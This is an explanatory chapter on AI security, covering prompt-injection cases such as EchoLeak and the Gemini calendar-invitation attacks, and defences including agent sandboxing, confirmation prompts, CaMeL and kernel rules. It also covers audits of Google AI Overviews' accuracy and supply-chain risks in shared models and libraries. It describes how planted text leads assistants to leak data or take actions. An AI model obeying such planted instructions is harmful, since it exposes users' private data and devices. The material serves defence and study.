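An assistant with this much access can cause harm even when nobody attacks it. In late 2024, Apple began using a language model to condense several notifications from one app into a single line on the iPhone's lock screen. In December, a summary of BBC headlines falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. The BBC had not reported this, but the line appeared under its name and icon. Another summary named the winner of a darts championship before the final was played.

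The BBC complained, and in January 2025 Apple switched off summaries for news and entertainment apps. It also put the remaining summaries in italics so that users could distinguish them from an app's own text. News summaries returned later that year in iOS 26 as an opt-in feature, with a warning that they may change a headline's meaning.

This was a silent failure of the kind described at the start. The phone delivered every notification, the model returned text of the right length, and no program exceeded its permissions. The BBC could not have prevented the error by testing its own app, because the operating system rewrote the text after the app sent it. Withdrawing the feature worked because summaries are a convenience and the original notifications were still there, but withdrawing an assistant would not undo a wrong message it had already sent.

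### How text becomes an instruction

Prompt injection occurs when a language model wrongly obeys instructions in a document, message or web page. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the day's emails, and one email tells AI assistants to forward the user's latest bank statement to a certain address. A person would find this odd and ignore it, but the model might forward the statement.

This happens because a model receives everything as one sequence of tokens. The program joins the operating system's standing instructions, the user's request and the emails, and the model predicts what should come next. The program can put markers around each email, but the model has only learned from examples how much weight to give them, and no code stops it from treating a sentence inside them as a request. The parameterised queries described earlier solved a similar problem in databases by sending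 a command and its values separately, but language models have no separate channel of that kind.

Apple explained the consequences to developers in *Secure your app*, a session at its 2026 conference. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the details of an action the user wanted, for instance by redirecting a message meant for the user's mother. In action poisoning, the attacker changes the action itself, so that an assistant asked to summarise an email opens a malicious web page and passes the email's text to it. Apple advises developers to treat anything an outsider can write as untrusted, including calendars, because anyone can send an invitation.

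Ordinary permissions don't stop either kind of attack. When a program asks to open a file, the operating system checks whether that program, running for that user, may read it. The assistant passes this check because the user gave it access to get help, and the file then goes to someone who could not have opened it directly. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because an outsider with no authority of their own uses the program's authority. Encryption also fails to stop these attacks because, according to Scientific American, it protects stored and transmitted data but cannot prevent an assistant from misusing access it already has.

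Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, argue that fixed permissions suit programs whose behaviour is known in advance, but not agents, which choose their actions as they run. They propose giving an agent narrow permissions, with limits on time and on the values it may use, and treating the model's output as a proposal that ordinary code accepts or rejects. The paper presents a design without measurements, but most of the defences below follow the same principle.

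Simon Willison, the programmer quoted earlier on Anthropic's bugs, calls the most dangerous combination of capabilities the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Removing any one prevents this kind of data theft, but a built-in assistant is useful largely because it has all three. Apple widens the last condition to any action with side effects, since an attacker can also do damage without sending data out, for example by deleting photos.

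9to5Mac reported that researchers manipulated Apple's on-device model into doing what they wanted in 76 of 100 tests. An attacker would still have needed an app that acted on the model's output. The researchers told Apple in October 2025, and the company added protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4.

### EchoLeak and the calendar invitations

The best-known case of data theft by this route is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. The security company Aim Labs disclosed it in June 2025. An attacker sent an employee an ordinary-looking email, which the employee did not have to open. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot searched the mailbox for relevant material and added the email to its prompt along with confidential documents. Instructions in the email led the model to put some of the confidential text in the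 address of an image. The employee's software fetched the image automatically, and the request carried the text out of the company.

Microsoft already had several defences against this chain. A filter looked for injected instructions, but the email got past it because it read like advice to a human recipient. Other rules removed links to outside sites and restricted where images could come from, and Aim Labs found gaps in both. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said that no customers had been affected. The chain depended as much on images loading automatically as on the model, and the software around a model is usually easier to fix than the model itself.

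Two months later, Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair published *Invitation Is All You Need*, which applied the idea to Gemini. They put instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. When the user asked Gemini about their calendar, the title entered the prompt, and the instructions could make Gemini delete events, turn on a boiler or open the shutters in a connected home. Some attacks took effect only after the user typed an ordinary reply such as "thanks", which made the action look like a response to the user. The researchers rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high or critical, a measure of severity rather than of how often attacks succeeded.

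The researchers had reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google added confirmation for more sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and classifiers to detect injected instructions. It said it knew of no real attack that used the method. The researchers estimated that such measures reduced the risk to between very low and medium.

Both attacks were demonstrations by researchers, who planted text for the assistant to read. An intruder could also steal the login of someone who runs a company's assistant, which repairing the model would not prevent. The company therefore also has to limit what the assistant can access, so that an assistant that answers staff questions, for example, cannot approve a transfer.

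### How Windows confines an agent

Two Microsoft documents, *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) and *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), describe how the preview of Copilot Actions limits what an agent can do. Microsoft assumes that someone will eventually mislead the model, so most of the design aims to limit the resulting harm.

| Part of the design | Threat it addresses | What remains |
|---|---|---|
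| Off by default, with a switch only for administrators | An agent on the PC of someone who never wanted one | The switch turns the features on for every user of the PC |
| Signed agents | Malicious agent software, which Windows can block | An honest agent that obeys planted text |
| Separate account | An agent with all of the user's rights | Files and folders open to every account |
| Separate workspace | An agent that watches or disturbs the user's desktop | Apps installed for all users |
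| Folder access | Theft or damage elsewhere in the user's profile | Six folders that hold most people's own files |
| Approval and takeover | A harmful step that the user recognises | Steps nobody sees |
| Logs | Doubt about who did what | The damage itself |

The separate account is the most important part, because without it a program that the agent starts would run as the user and could open everything the user can. Windows treats the agent much like another person with a login on the same machine, so in the preview, people who tried to shut down a PC while Copilot was working could see a warning that someone else was still using it.

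The account also makes actions traceable. Microsoft (2025) attributes everything done in the workspace to the agent's own identity, so an investigator can tell whether the user or the agent deleted a file. Microsoft's principles also call for a log that reveals any tampering. To find out why the agent deleted the file, an investigator would need a more detailed record. Sharma and Shah want one that covers what the agent observed, what it proposed, which rule allowed the action and what happened. In an attack like EchoLeak, only the record of what the agent had read would point to the malicious email.

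The workspace is a separate Windows session with its own desktop. Microsoft says it is more efficient for common tasks than a full virtual machine, which simulates a computer running its own copy of Windows. In later preview versions, connectors, which let agents use an app or system tool directly, also run inside the workspace by default.

Folder access is the weakest part. At first, turning on the experimental features let agents read and change files in six folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. By December 2025, Windows asked for consent by default, and users could choose "always", "ask every time" or "never" for each agent, but the choice still covered all six folders together. Files from strangers arrive in Downloads, and many people keep tax returns in Documents. An agent that can read both folders has access to private data and untrusted content, so a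 way to send information out would complete Willison's trifecta. A user who wants help with one downloaded file could be safer copying it to a folder made for the agent and refusing access to the other six.

Microsoft's principles and its product also differed on approval. Under the principles, users approve all requests for their data and all actions taken. According to the description of Copilot Actions, the agent "may request additional user approval" for sensitive steps, and users can watch its progress and take over. This weaker version is probably the only practical one, since an agent that clicks hundreds of times cannot request approval for every click, but it requires some way to decide which steps are sensitive.

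### Asking the user

Apple's system decides whether to ask the user before running an action partly by fixed rules. When a developer connects an app to Siri through one of Apple's standard action types, the action inherits that type's risk rating. Deleting photos, for example, counts as destructive. Before running an action, the system considers this rating together with the current situation and asks the user if the risk is high. If the user refuses, the action does not run.

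An action that looks harmless by itself can be risky in some situations. Apple gives the example of a kitchen timer with a text label. An attacker who gets the assistant to set a timer gains nothing immediately, but can put instructions in the label. When the user asks days later which timers are running, the label enters the new prompt and the attack resumes in a conversation that had contained nothing suspicious. The system may therefore ask the user to confirm a timer when untrusted text is present and skip the confirmation otherwise.

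The phone's lock is a second check, and it doesn't depend on the model being right or the user paying attention. Anyone holding a phone, including a thief, can use Siri without unlocking it. Each standard action has a minimum rule about whether the phone must be unlocked. Developers can make the rule stricter, but an app that tries to weaken it won't compile.

Developers who build their own agents with Apple's tools have to write the confirmation step themselves. Apple provides a function that runs before every tool call and can block it. In the sample code, this function asks the user before a tool orders tea and lets every other tool run. If a developer copied this pattern and later added a tool for booking flights, that tool would run without asking the user. Asking before every tool call, except for tools on a list known to be safe, would avoid this problem, but users would have to answer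 more questions.

Asking users for permission more often carries its own risk, because people learn to approve requests by habit. In 2012, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that only 17% of Android users paid attention to permissions when installing an app, and only 3% of those surveyed could correctly answer all three questions about what the permissions meant. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code approved 93% of its permission prompts. Most of those requests were presumably reasonable, so the approval rate does not prove carelessness. But the habit forms because people who have approved many harmless requests have little reason to read the next one closely.

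Confirmation prompts work best when they are rare and show the user something they can judge. "Send bank-statement.pdf to this address?" might help against data poisoning, if the address comes from the program that will send the message and not from the model's description. A generic prompt such as "Allow Siri to continue?" does not help. Confining an agent reduces the number of prompts. In Anthropic's internal use, a sandbox that limited Claude Code's access to files and the network cut permission prompts by 84%, because actions inside the limits no longer needed approval.

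### Training and marking

Suppliers also train models to ignore instructions in untrusted text. This requires no extra clicks from the user and no changes to apps. A related method, spotlighting, puts special markers around outside text to show that the model should not follow instructions in it. Apple recommends spotlighting but classes it as probabilistic, since an attacker can write text that cancels the markers' effect. It advises developers to rely first on deterministic checks, which always give the same result in the same situation and are easier to audit.

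In Anthropic's August 2025 tests of a browser agent, planted instructions succeeded in 23.6% of attempts without the company's new safeguards and in 11.2% with them. Newer models resist such attacks better, but a low success rate is less reassuring here than it would be for random errors. If an attack works on 1% of users and the attacker sends invitations to 10,000 people whose assistants read them, about 100 attacks will succeed.

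Attackers can also adapt to defences. *The Attacker Moves Second*, which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in October 2025, tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original evaluations of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero. Attacks designed for each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Good results against old attacks are therefore weak evidence that a defence will stop new ones, as with spam filters.

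### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, fixes the plan before any model reads untrusted text, so it does not rely on the model to resist malicious instructions in that text. For example, if a user asks an assistant to email the minutes of Monday's meeting to Bob, whose address is in the meeting notes, CaMeL fixes the steps before any model reads the notes.

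1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program: find the minutes, find Bob's address in the notes, send the minutes to that address.
2. An ordinary interpreter runs the program. When it needs the address, it gives the notes to a second model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
3. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with the people allowed to see it.
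4. Before it sends the email, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy, for instance that minutes may go only to people who were at the meeting.

If someone has planted an instruction to delete all files in the notes, it has no effect because the program contains no step that deletes files. This prevents action poisoning. An attacker could still replace Bob's address, and the fixed plan would then send the minutes to the wrong person. The labels and the policy are meant to stop this kind of data poisoning.

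On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and travel tasks with planted attacks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. Losing seven percentage points seems acceptable for an assistant with access to a bank account.

CaMeL's guarantee covers actions that the policies describe, and somebody has to write those policies for every tool. A policy that allowed emails to anyone would let the minutes go to the attacker. The guarantee also does not cover the content of text, so if a malicious email causes the second model to write a false summary, the user will still read it. Some requests, such as "Do what my manager asks in this email", leave little to plan in advance because the instructions are in the email. CaMeL can then refuse or ask the user, but asking brings back the problem of habit.

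### Rules enforced by the kernel

An agent that can run programs can get around checks on its tool calls. Suppose a rule forbids the agent to use its "delete file" tool in the Documents folder. The agent can still write a script that deletes the files and run it with a permitted tool, because the check examines only the request to run the script. The kernel handles every deletion, whichever program makes it, so a check there could also block the script's deletions.

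Ordinary sandboxes use the kernel to control which files and network addresses a program can reach. But many useful rules depend on the order of events. A programmer may want to let an agent save a change to the shared code only after it has run the tests, and a company may want to block network connections only from programs that have read a confidential file.

A prototype from 2026 enforces rules of this kind with eBPF, the Linux facility that LearnedCache uses for its cache model. Unlike LearnedCache, it uses explicit rules and makes no learned decisions in the kernel. The prototype tracks information as it moves between files and programs, so a script that the agent starts remains subject to the agent's rules. When it blocks an action, it also reports to the agent which rule applied. An ordinary sandbox often returns only "permission denied", and the agent may then waste time trying other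 ways to do the same thing. In tests on coding and safety tasks, the prototype improved compliance, including on indirect routes that checks on tool calls had missed, and added 1.9% to 8.4% overhead.

In this design, the agent can declare the rules itself because it has the details of the task. This is convenient when the risk is a forgotten instruction. To protect against prompt injection, the rules must be set before the agent reads any outside text, and the agent must not be able to loosen them afterwards. Otherwise, an attacker who can change the agent's plan could also change its rules.

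The kernel can also monitor only its own machine. It can stop a program from reading a file or opening a connection, but if the agent is allowed to use a web email service, the kernel can't tell a harmless reply from a stolen document, because both are encrypted traffic to the same address. EchoLeak took place largely on Microsoft's servers, out of reach of any rule in the employee's kernel, and the calendar attacks used Google's services to control devices in the home. The service that carries out such actions has to check them.

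## Models inside search engines

A search engine also reads untrusted pages on a user's behalf. It can't normally send an email or delete a file, so the main danger is that someone believes a wrong answer and acts on it.

Search engines use models for two jobs. A ranking model orders pages, and its mistakes can place a poor page too high or a good one too low. The user still sees several titles and site names and can choose among them. An answer model writes a few paragraphs above those results, as in Google's AI Overviews, so its mistakes appear in a finished answer. Featured snippets, an older Google feature, are between the two because they copy a passage from a single page.

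### From query to citation

To produce an AI Overview, Google's software interprets the query, retrieves pages from its index, ranks them and passes material to a language model, which writes an answer with links. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Copilot follow similar steps when they search the web. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to collect examples of these assistants' errors. Its *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) includes errors that could arise at different steps.

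Retrieval fails when the software misses the best page or when no good page exists. Ranking can favour a page that is out of date. Copilot, for example, gave NATO's membership as 30 and left out Sweden. It cited a 2023 news story accurately, but by the time it answered, Sweden had joined and NATO had 32 members.

The model can also misreport a good source. In May 2025, ChatGPT named Francis as the current Pope, although Francis had died and the page it cited named Leo XIV. *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026) describes a related error, in which a model merges true facts about different people into a false statement about one of them.

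The last step adds the links, which can be wrong even when the text is right. In an answer about Türkiye and the EU, ChatGPT linked to a Wikipedia article that did not exist. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found that 29.8% of the sites cited in Google's AI Overviews appeared nowhere on the first page of results for the same query. *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Google published a document on how it selects the links.

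### Authority, clicks and volume

Unlike chatbot users, people who see Google's AI Overviews in ordinary search results have not necessarily chosen to ask a model, and some may not realise that a model wrote the text. More than two billion people see these overviews, and their trust in the search engine makes them more likely to trust the answers. Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026) reports that Google's AI search features gave right and wrong answers with similar confidence in tests by the child-safety group Common Sense.

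Links protect users only if users open them. In a randomised field experiment, Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen found that AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% and increased searches that ended without a click by 33%. Radsch (2026) stresses in *No Cure Without Evidence?* that the experiment found no measurable improvement in how users rated the search. The drop in clicks doesn't prove that people were misled, since many may have got a correct answer without clicking.

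*Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews*, an interview study, found that most participants who read the Overviews doubted them, and none reported ending their search there. One participant scrolled past the Overviews because of a well-known answer about eating rocks. But people may be more careful when a researcher is watching, so the experiment is better evidence of everyday behaviour.

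Even a low error rate produces many errors at Google's scale. Popular Science's *Study* puts the company's volume at more than five trillion searches in 2026. Suppose Google handles five trillion searches a year, or about 13.7 billion a day, that one in ten shows a generated answer, and that 1% of those answers are wrong. Google would show 13.7 million wrong answers a day. Most would probably be trivial, but if one in 10,000 gave dangerous medical advice, that would still make 1,370 a day. Someone who read five answers a day would see a wrong one only about every 20 days, which is rare enough for them to keep trusting the feature.

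### Rocks and glue

In May 2024, Google extended AI Overviews to everyone in the United States, and within weeks people were sharing absurd answers, including advice to eat rocks and to use glue to keep cheese on pizza. Google's *AI Overviews*, a blog post from that month, explains that almost nobody had searched for "How many rocks should I eat?" before. Few pages discussed the question seriously, but a geological software company had republished a satirical article about it, and the Overview linked to that page. The glue advice came from a joke on a discussion forum.

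Google called the first case a "data void", a subject with little good material on the web. It argued that Overviews generally do not invent facts the way chatbots do, because the software looks for support in top results. It also said that many of the most alarming screenshots were fake and that Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets in its own tests.

Google made more than a dozen changes to AI Overviews. It improved its detection of nonsensical queries, limited the use of satire and forum posts as sources, and stopped showing Overviews for some queries where they had not helped. It reported policy violations on fewer than one in seven million unique queries with an Overview. That figure covers harmful or obscene content, so it is weak evidence about ordinary factual errors.

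### Audits of accuracy and support

Auditors can check whether an answer is true or whether the cited pages support it. An answer can pass either test and fail the other; the rocks answer, for instance, was false but had a source.

Xu and colleagues tested whether the pages cited in Google's AI Overviews support the claims made there. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, they sent Google 55,393 trending queries and collected 7,583 Overviews. A language model split the Overviews into single claims and compared 98,020 of them with the text of the cited pages. It found support for 89.0% of the claims. Another 7.0% did not appear on any cited page, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed about the remaining 1.4%. People checked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98.

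The 11% figure for unsupported claims is probably too high. The researchers did not read cited videos or social media posts, which might have supported some claims. Under the most generous assumption about those sources, the figure would fall to 5.3%. Weather pages had also changed between Google's answer and the researchers' visit, so some correct forecasts were counted as errors.

Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, tested Google's AI Overviews for the *New York Times* using SimpleQA, a benchmark of difficult factual questions with known answers. It used GPT-5 to check whether each Overview answered the question correctly, and its own model to check whether the sources supported every claim. Accuracy rose from 85% in October 2025 to 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. But the share of correct answers that readers could not verify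 from the links also rose, from 37% to 56%, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. Only 39% of the February answers were both correct and fully supported.

Many of the errors were small. Search Engine Land lists an Overview that gave 1987 instead of 1986 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum. Another linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's website but stated there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction.

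Google replied that the study had "serious holes". A spokesperson objected that it used one AI to grade another, relied on an old benchmark full of errors and did not reflect real searches (The Deep View, *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, 2026). The last objection is the strongest, because questions chosen for their difficulty can't show the error rate for everyday searches. The errors in the benchmark probably matter less, since Oumi says that Gemini models' scores on a corrected version are within about three percentage points of their original scores. Oumi checked its graders by hand, but one of the samples contained only 25 answers. It also compared claims only with the passages that Google's links highlighted, so it could miss support elsewhere on the page.

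Oumi also did not test whether people would have found better answers without the Overviews. That comparison matters to users because ordinary web pages contain errors too.

### Health questions

In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues submitted 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which physicians list what a good answer to each question should contain and which errors it should avoid. Google returned an Overview for 96.4% of the questions.

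GPT-4.1 graded the answers against the physicians' lists. The answers earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Missing content accounted for 89% of the lost accuracy points. Physicians had named specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claims for 2,065 questions, and 22.2% of the Overviews for those questions contained at least one. On questions about possible emergencies, the Overviews recommended care with suitable urgency 94.9% of the time.

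The completeness score is partly due to the format, because the physicians' lists were meant for longer chatbot replies. The questions were also long, averaging 44 words. The finding on harmful claims is more worrying, since a short answer can avoid a dangerous error as easily as a long one.

The cited pages also often failed to support the Overviews' statements. Using a separate model, HallOumi, the researchers estimated that the pages supported 47.1% of the statements it could check, or 56.7% after correcting for the model's strictness. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The Overview included advice to keep the child awake, which appeared in none of the cited pages.

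The three audits give very different figures for support, partly because they asked different questions and checked different evidence:

| Audit | Questions | Evidence | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches, mostly one to three words | Text of all the cited pages | 89% |
| Oumi | Difficult factual questions | Passages highlighted by the links | 67% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Long health questions | Pages cited for the statement | 57%, after correction |

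In the audit by Xu and colleagues, health was the best-supported category, at 94.8%, but it contained only 74 Overviews. The two results are compatible if short health queries are easier to answer from a single page.

Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between support and accuracy, and overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them. The model may have answered largely from its training, or the software may have looked for matching links afterwards. The audit doesn't show which happened, but in either case a link would be a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

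*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,508 real queries about pregnancy and baby care, relying on human graders. When an Overview and a featured snippet appeared on the same page, their information was inconsistent in 33% of cases. Only 11% of Overviews and 7% of snippets contained any medical safeguard. Snippets predate Overviews, so the lack of safeguards did not begin with generated answers.

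### News questions

The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the largest study of news answers, tested assistants that search the web, not AI Overviews. Broadcasters in 18 countries, 22 in all, put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists graded 2,709 replies generated in May and June 2025.

They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the replies. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of replies, while 20% had significant problems with accuracy. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its replies, mainly because of its sourcing. In the BBC's own tests, the share of replies with a significant problem fell from 51% in the first round to 37%.

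Each prompt asked the assistant to use one broadcaster's material where possible, and that broadcaster's journalists graded the reply. They knew the material well but had a stake in how the assistants used it. The assistants have since moved to newer models, so the percentages may no longer apply. Google's published response was general. According to The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*, Gemini's website had previously carried a statement welcoming feedback.

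In an earlier test, Columbia University's Tow Center gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify each article. Together the tools were wrong more than 60% of the time, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3 (Fortune, 2025).

### How publishers influence the answers

Website owners have long tried to rise in search rankings. Many now also write pages so that answer models will use them, a practice called generative engine optimization. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content (2026)* reviews experiments on the subject. Aggarwal and colleagues found that authoritative wording, quotations, statistics and citations can affect whether a page appears in an answer. Nestaas and colleagues showed that a page's content can bias a model towards products chosen by an attacker. A false claim in a confident style may be enough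 to do this without prompt injection.

Forums and social media make manipulation easier because anyone can post there. Mochizuki and colleagues found that user-generated content supplied about 30% of the citations in generated answers to political queries. This figure measures exposure to manipulation, not how often manipulation succeeds.

At least one alleged fraud has used the method. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* that the FBI accuses an Oregon man and a partner of taking $1.3 million from dozens of women. Manipulated Overviews allegedly helped convince the women that the man was a professional American football player. Even someone who sensibly checks a stranger's story on Google may be misled, because if few other pages mention the person, a handful of planted ones may be all the software can find.

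Errors can also spread between models without an attacker. If an Overview gives a wrong dose and a health website uses a model to write an article that repeats it, Google may then retrieve that article and cite it as a source for the wrong dose. Hu and colleagues note that Healthline, a site with high quality ratings, has published AI-generated articles. Agnoli and colleagues name it among the commercial publishers that appear more often in Overview citations than in ordinary results. Neither audit measured how often an error returns to Overviews in this way.

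Xu and colleagues describe a slower, economic version of this loop. At least half of the pages cited in Overviews carry advertising, so publishers lose income when users don't click. If publishers then produce fewer good pages, the model will have to rely more on weaker sources, and the researchers expect its answers to become less faithful. But they found almost no relationship between a source's quality and how well it supported the answer, which makes that last step doubtful. The greater risk may be that the model summarizes worse pages faithfully.

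### Which safeguards help

The simplest safeguard is to withhold the Overview and show only the ordinary search results. Google appears to do this for politics, where 7.5% of trending queries produced an Overview, compared with 13.7% overall. The figure was 26.6% for health and almost 100% for the long questions in the HealthBench audit. Agnoli and colleagues urge Google to disable Overviews for health questions that are too complex or risky. Disabling them for all health questions would also remove the emergency advice, which was usually good, so in emergencies a short fixed message to seek care would be better than no message.

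Source filters have had a visible effect. User-generated platforms supplied 14.2% of the links in Overviews but 41.4% of first-page results. Among the sites that Xu and colleagues could rate, those linked in Overviews were more credible on average than those in first-page results. In health, by contrast, Agnoli and colleagues found that the cited pages scored slightly lower, though they rated individual pages instead of whole sites. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation (2026)* proposes a finer filter against planted material, which removes sources that resemble known attacks and keeps doubtful ones only as a fallback. This filter will need regular updates, as spam filters do.

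A support check would compare each sentence with its source before the user sees it. Current checkers would also delete supported sentences. When Agnoli and colleagues compared HallOumi with people on 100 statements, people judged 67 to be supported. A filter based on HallOumi would have removed 16 of those and kept three of the 33 unsupported ones. Losing supported sentences may be acceptable for medical advice, where a missing sentence often does less harm than an invented one. But the check can't detect an error in the source, so it would have passed the advice to eat rocks.

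Correction after complaints happens last and covers the fewest cases. In January 2026, the *Guardian* found a Google AI Overview that warned people with pancreatic cancer against fatty food. Doctors normally recommend the reverse, and specialists feared that following the Overview could lead to more deaths, according to Health Tech World's *Google’s AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026). The newspaper also found misleading answers about liver tests. According to a summary of the Guardian's *Google AI Overviews put people at risk of harm*, Google replied that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots, and that the Overviews linked to reputable sources and recommended expert advice.

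IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* reports that Google then removed the Overviews for certain liver-test queries, but slightly reworded versions still produced them. Blocking a query prevents the mistake only for that wording, and the model can still make it for others. After each complaint, Google would need to test a range of related questions. Even then, it would learn only of errors that somebody had recognised, and people may miss errors because they usually search for answers they don't know.

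## Risks inherited from shared models and libraries

Google can change a faulty AI Overview for every user at once because it runs the model itself. Many integrators instead download a model that someone else trained and run it on their own machines, so any flaw in the download becomes part of their product.

### What a download contains

Suppose the shop stops paying for an API and downloads an open language model to label its customers' messages. It takes in several things besides the weights:

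| Part | What it does | Example of a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine the model's answers | A bias or a planted behaviour |
| Training and fine-tuning data | Shaped the weights, but often stay unpublished | Documents that an attacker wrote |
| Loading code | Builds the model in memory | Hidden code that steals passwords |
| Tokenizer and chat template | Turn a conversation into tokens | A customer's text that counts as a system marker |
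| Serving library | Runs the model and answers requests | A network port that lets strangers run commands |
| Licence | Sets the permitted uses | Terms that forbid the shop's use |

Engineers can fix a coding mistake in a new version, but a flaw that a model has learned is spread across its weights, so they usually train the model further or put a filter around it.

Fixing a library's code can leave a flaw that the model has learned. A tokenizer uses reserved tokens to mark where each turn of a conversation begins. *Nameless Tokenization* (2026) reports that every widely used chat tokenizer lets an outsider's text produce these markers, so a customer's message to a shop's chatbot could imitate the shop's own instructions. Tokenizers can be changed to treat such text as ordinary words, but the model has also learned what those words mean. In one attack that used a forged system message, five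 models followed the message more often after the change (68.0% of the time on average, up from 46.9%).

### Model files that run code

Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, stores instructions for rebuilding an object. Loading a pickle file carries out those instructions, some of which import a function and call it. Complex models need this flexibility, but an attacker can use it to call a function that runs operating system commands. Those commands run while the file is loading, before the model processes any input.

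Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, removes this danger by storing a model's weights without any code. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes a file with a header of at most 100 MB that lists the blocks of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that outside auditors found no critical flaw that would let a file run code.

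Safetensors is now the default on Hugging Face, but pickle is still in use. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found pickle files in 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3% of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The difference suggests that publishers of new models use pickle less, but it doesn't measure a decline, because the earlier count includes models that had been online for years. Publishers often leave an old pickle copy beside the safetensors version.

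Scanners inspect a pickle file without loading it, usually by comparing the functions it imports with a list of dangerous ones. These scanners miss dangerous functions missing from the list and harmful code that the file reaches indirectly. In a test on 84 malicious models, some real and some made for the test, one scanner missed nine and another missed 40.

Scanners also raise false alarms. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. Of 8,859 files with a scan result on Hugging Face, about a third were labelled "caution" and only 21 "unsafe". Engineers who see that many cautions may learn to ignore them, as people do with permission prompts.

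A restricted loader carries out a file's instructions only if every function they use is on an approved list. PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, has restricted loading this way by default since November 2024. Its loader stopped all 84 malicious models tested but also refused 95 of 252 harmless ones. Kellas and colleagues report that some library maintainers switch the restriction off so that their models will load.

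Some repositories also contain ordinary Python code that runs when the model loads, even if the weight file is safe. Unusual model designs need such code, and users must allow it through a setting called "trust_remote_code". *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found custom code in 36,697 Hugging Face repositories, 1.74% of the total. Scanners for model files mostly don't examine it. A general code checker reported a weakness in 7.7% of these repositories, but most of its findings were minor, so that figure is a poor measure of danger. An integrator who needs such a model can read the code, pin the exact version of the repository, and load the model in a sandbox without passwords or network access.

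### Copied code in inference servers

Pickle is just as dangerous when servers use it to exchange messages. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* describes a flaw the company found in 2024 in Llama Stack, Meta's software for running its models. The program accepted network messages without checking who had sent them, then loaded them with pickle, so anyone who could reach the port could run commands on the server.

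Meta fixed the flaw in October 2024 by switching to a format that holds only data. Oligo then found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. Developers had copied whole files between projects, and the vulnerable file in SGLang began with "Adapted from vLLM". vLLM and NVIDIA released fixes in May 2025, and Modular followed in June. When Oligo published its account, SGLang's fixes were incomplete and Microsoft's research program Sarathi-Serve was still unpatched.

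Because these projects had copied their messaging code, each team had to find and repair its own version. If they had all used one library instead, a new version of it could have fixed them all. Oligo, which sells a product that detects such flaws, also found thousands of ports of this type open to the internet, some of them clearly on working inference servers. It did not establish how many could be attacked.

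### The LiteLLM compromise

A harmful release of a shared library can reach every user within hours. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of the language model gateway LiteLLM. The code collected cloud credentials, database passwords and access keys, and sent them to the attackers.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that the project ran while preparing its releases. Attackers had compromised Trivy and apparently used it to steal the credentials for publishing LiteLLM. They then uploaded malicious versions directly to PyPI, the main download site for Python libraries. The public source code did not contain the malicious code, so customers could not have found the attack by reviewing it. According to Datadog Security Labs, the same campaign had already compromised several other software projects, and three days after the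 LiteLLM attack it reached telnyx, a library for telephone services.

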